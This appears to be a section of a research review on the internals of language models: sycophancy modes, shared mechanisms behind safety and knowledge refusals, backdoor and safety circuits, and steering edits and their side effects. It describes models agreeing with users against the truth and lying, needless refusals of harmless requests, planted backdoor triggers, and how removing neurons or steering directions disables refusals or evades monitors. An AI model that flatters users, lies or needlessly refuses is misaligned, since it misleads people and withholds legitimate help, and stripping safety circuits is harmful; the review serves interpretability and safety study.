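Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, argue that it consists of several behaviours. They gave Gemma-2-9B-it 948 situations with social pressure to agree, and told it to play five characters. Three agreed for different reasons (to keep relations warm, to win approval or to avoid conflict), one was neutral and one was anti-sycophantic. The answers were hard to tell apart from the text alone. A language model identified the right character 57.8 per cent of the time. Classifiers using Gemma's activations separated the characters perfectly from layer 14 onwards.

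The modes were much less separate in the attention heads. The researchers ablated each of the 96 heads in six layers and called a head selective for a mode if ablating it disrupted that mode at least 1.5 times as much as it disrupted the other two on average. They also looked for a few directions that represent each mode. They added eight of these directions to the model's state under the neutral character, and separately removed 32 from its state under the sycophantic one.

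| Mode | Selective heads | Behaviour recovered by adding directions | Effect of removing directions, relative to removing the layer's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping relations warm | 26 | 86% | 6.3% |
| Winning approval | 0 | 98% | 0.8% |
| Avoiding conflict | 0 | 40% | 1.2% |

Approval-seeking is the most compact mode in activation space, but it has no heads of its own and relies on a hub of heads that all three modes use. Finding a compact direction for a behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a compact set of heads produces it. Of the recovery figures, only the 98 per cent for approval-seeking is reliable, because those for the other two modes vary enormously between situations.

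The 26 selective heads also affect the other modes. A head that barely qualifies as selective has two thirds as much effect on the other modes as on the warm mode. In the warm mode, ablating the ten most important heads together had only 4.4 per cent of the effect of removing a whole layer's output.

The directions also show why inactivity is poor evidence of absence. Adding them is enough to produce approval-seeking, but removing them hardly changes the model's predictions. This may be partly because the researchers removed them only at the last token of the prompt, so later layers could still get the information from earlier tokens.

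A monitor that only identified the nearest of the three modes would raise frequent false alarms. Under the neutral character, the model's state was closest to the conflict-avoiding mode in 84.7 per cent of comparisons, although its answers were far less sycophantic. A monitor that also had neutral examples for comparison could avoid these false alarms, because the neutral states formed a separate cluster.

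*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) reports that the same small set of heads takes part in both sycophancy and lying in twelve open models. Sycophancy was about ten times rarer in Llama 3.3 70B than in Llama 3.1 70B, but the circuit was still present and interventions could still affect it. A behaviour can therefore almost disappear from tests while the model keeps the circuit for it.

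The same heads detect that a statement is false and drive the model's agreement with it, so removing them might also make the model worse at noticing errors. The sharing partly helps monitoring, because classifiers trained to detect sycophancy also worked on lying. Such a classifier could catch both, but an operator would not know from it which one was happening.

### Two reasons to refuse

A model may refuse a request because it is unsafe or because the model does not know the answer. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared these two kinds of refusal using 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. In one set, the prompts ask for the phone number of a fictional character, a private individual, a public library and a building's management office. The model should refuse the first two and answer the others.

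For each of the two kinds of refusal, the researchers computed a direction by averaging the difference between the model's states on the refused prompts and on their answerable counterparts. At the layer where the two directions were most alike, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 in three models and in retrained versions of them.

The researchers then scored every head by how far it moved the state along each direction. Most heads scored close to zero. High-scoring heads tended to contribute to both kinds of refusal, though a smaller number contributed mainly to one. Ablating the five strongest shared heads reduced the common part of the two directions more than ablating random heads. The researchers suggest that a shared mechanism first commits the model to refusing and that later layers supply the reason.

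If so, the shared heads have a general function, and an engineer who weakened them to stop needless safety refusals might also make the model invent answers to questions it cannot answer. But Son and colleagues measured how ablation changed the model's position along a direction, not whether the model refused, and they do not claim to have found a complete circuit. Heads classed as specific to one kind of refusal can also affect the other. In the retrained Gemma model, ablating the heads classed as specific to missing knowledge also shifted the model's state on unsafe requests.

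Classifiers also transfer better from safety refusals to knowledge refusals than the other way round. A classifier trained on safety refusals distinguished knowledge refusals from their answerable counterparts with 80 to 86 per cent accuracy, so a monitor based on it would often fire when the model just lacked an answer. A classifier trained on knowledge refusals reached only 58 to 63 per cent on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

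### The case for compact safety circuits

In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that safety behaviours depend on small circuits that are separate from a model's general abilities. Their clearest evidence comes from backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants during training and activates with a trigger. One backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuse any request that began with a certain phrase. Removing 0.42 per cent of the model's neurons (counting units in the attention layers) reduced these refusals from 100 per cent to almost zero. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 68.8 to 67.2. The method was less effective when the trigger was a poetic style, which still activated the backdoor 30.1 per cent of the time on a new dataset.

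The researchers also looked for the parts of the same model that ordinary safety training relies on. They found that refusals of harmful requests depended on about 3 per cent of the heads and less than 1 per cent of the neurons. Removing these lowered the MMLU score by 5.5 points and the score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday situations, by 1.8. When the search could choose only whole heads, the MMLU score fell by 10.4 points. This fits the earlier evidence that smaller units are more specific to a task.

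Isolating the circuit also helped protect safety during later training. Ordinary training for helpfulness reduced the share of harmless answers on one test from 95.0 to 89.3 per cent. When the researchers excluded the circuit from this training, the share stayed at about 94 per cent. *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* (Zhao et al., 2025) uses a related method that separates safety neurons from "foundation neurons" to preserve safety during later training. So although safety and helpfulness shared neurons in Chen and colleagues' models, training can improve helpfulness mainly through other parts of the model.

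The evidence that the circuits are separate is weaker. The backdoor circuit that works on its own contains about 1.7 per cent of the neurons, but the cleaned model is missing only 0.42 per cent, so at least about three quarters of that circuit must still be in the cleaned model. The overlap that Yu and colleagues report suggests that nearly all of it is. That overlap is small because the circuit is small, though they treat its size as a sign of separation.

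"The safety circuit" could similarly mean either the set of heads and neurons that can prevent harmful answers by itself or the set whose removal disables refusals. The first set has about a tenth as many heads as the second, but nearly twice as many neurons. A network that refused everything would also give no harmful answers, so giving none doesn't show that the first set alone can tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

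The side effects may be larger than they look because the researchers measured them with only three tests, which covered mathematics, knowledge and everyday situations. None of these measured whether the model still admitted when it did not know something, the ability most likely to share heads with safety refusals.

### Editing directions instead of components

When a component has parallel outputs, engineers can avoid some of these side effects by editing one direction instead of removing the component. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) reports that one direction was enough to control safety refusals in two open models, and that adding more helped little. These directions did not fully cover refusal in other contexts, so they are at least partly specific to safety.

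A direction can also be shared, to an extent that depends on the model. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared function vectors, the task signals described earlier, with other directions of the same size. In Llama, the right vector had an effect of 0.824 on a normalised scale, while four comparison directions had effects between −0.316 and 0.085. In Qwen, the right vector had an effect of 0.544, but three comparison vectors had larger effects, from 0.612 to 0.665. A random direction had an effect of only 0.175 in Qwen, so the effect still depended on which direction was used.

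Directions in the weights have the same problem. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) trained models on a mixture of maths problems and harmful examples. They then removed the part of the weight change that lay along the main directions of earlier safety training. Harmful answers became less severe, but maths accuracy also fell. Compared with removing random directions, accuracy fell faster and harmfulness fell at about the same rate. They conclude that any training, useful or harmful, has a large effect along these directions. The experiments covered five models and only linear methods, so a nonlinear separation remains possible.

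Researchers disagree about whether the angles between directions predict side effects. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), whose title reflects the optimistic view, cites work in which a vector's similarity to the refusal direction predicted how much it would weaken safety. In that work, however, removing the refusal direction from the vector did not fully restore safety. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) cites studies in which similarity predicted the results poorly and perpendicular vectors still interfered with each other. A change in a direction's effect would explain these findings, and editing the direction does not solve that problem.

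### Testing on unrelated tasks

Testing a model on many tasks can reveal sharing that a test of one behaviour misses. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a few "universal" heads in Llama and Qwen models whose removal harms performance on many tasks and often makes the model repeat itself or produce nonsense. Researchers who only counted harmful answers could mistake this damage for a safety improvement, because nonsensical answers contain no harmful advice.

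*Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) found small sets of heads whose removal improved accuracy on a benchmark. It also proved, in a simplified model of attention, that removing one head can help one task and harm another, even when training has found the best joint solution for both. Better training would therefore not necessarily make it safe to remove a head.

The difficulty of the tests matters as well as their range. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) examined edits meant to stop models from refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous. The edited models still refused most standard harmful requests but refused far less often under adversarial attacks, so ordinary safety tests would have missed the damage.

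Even a broad test can miss sharing if a backup component hides the damage, as happened with the borrow heads in the small arithmetic models. The damage might then appear only when a later edit disables the backup. If an edit causes no failures on 3,000 randomly chosen prompts, a tester can be about 95 per cent confident that it causes fewer than one failure per 1,000 prompts of the same kind. That estimate does not cover kinds of prompt that the tester did not sample, where a switched function could go unnoticed.
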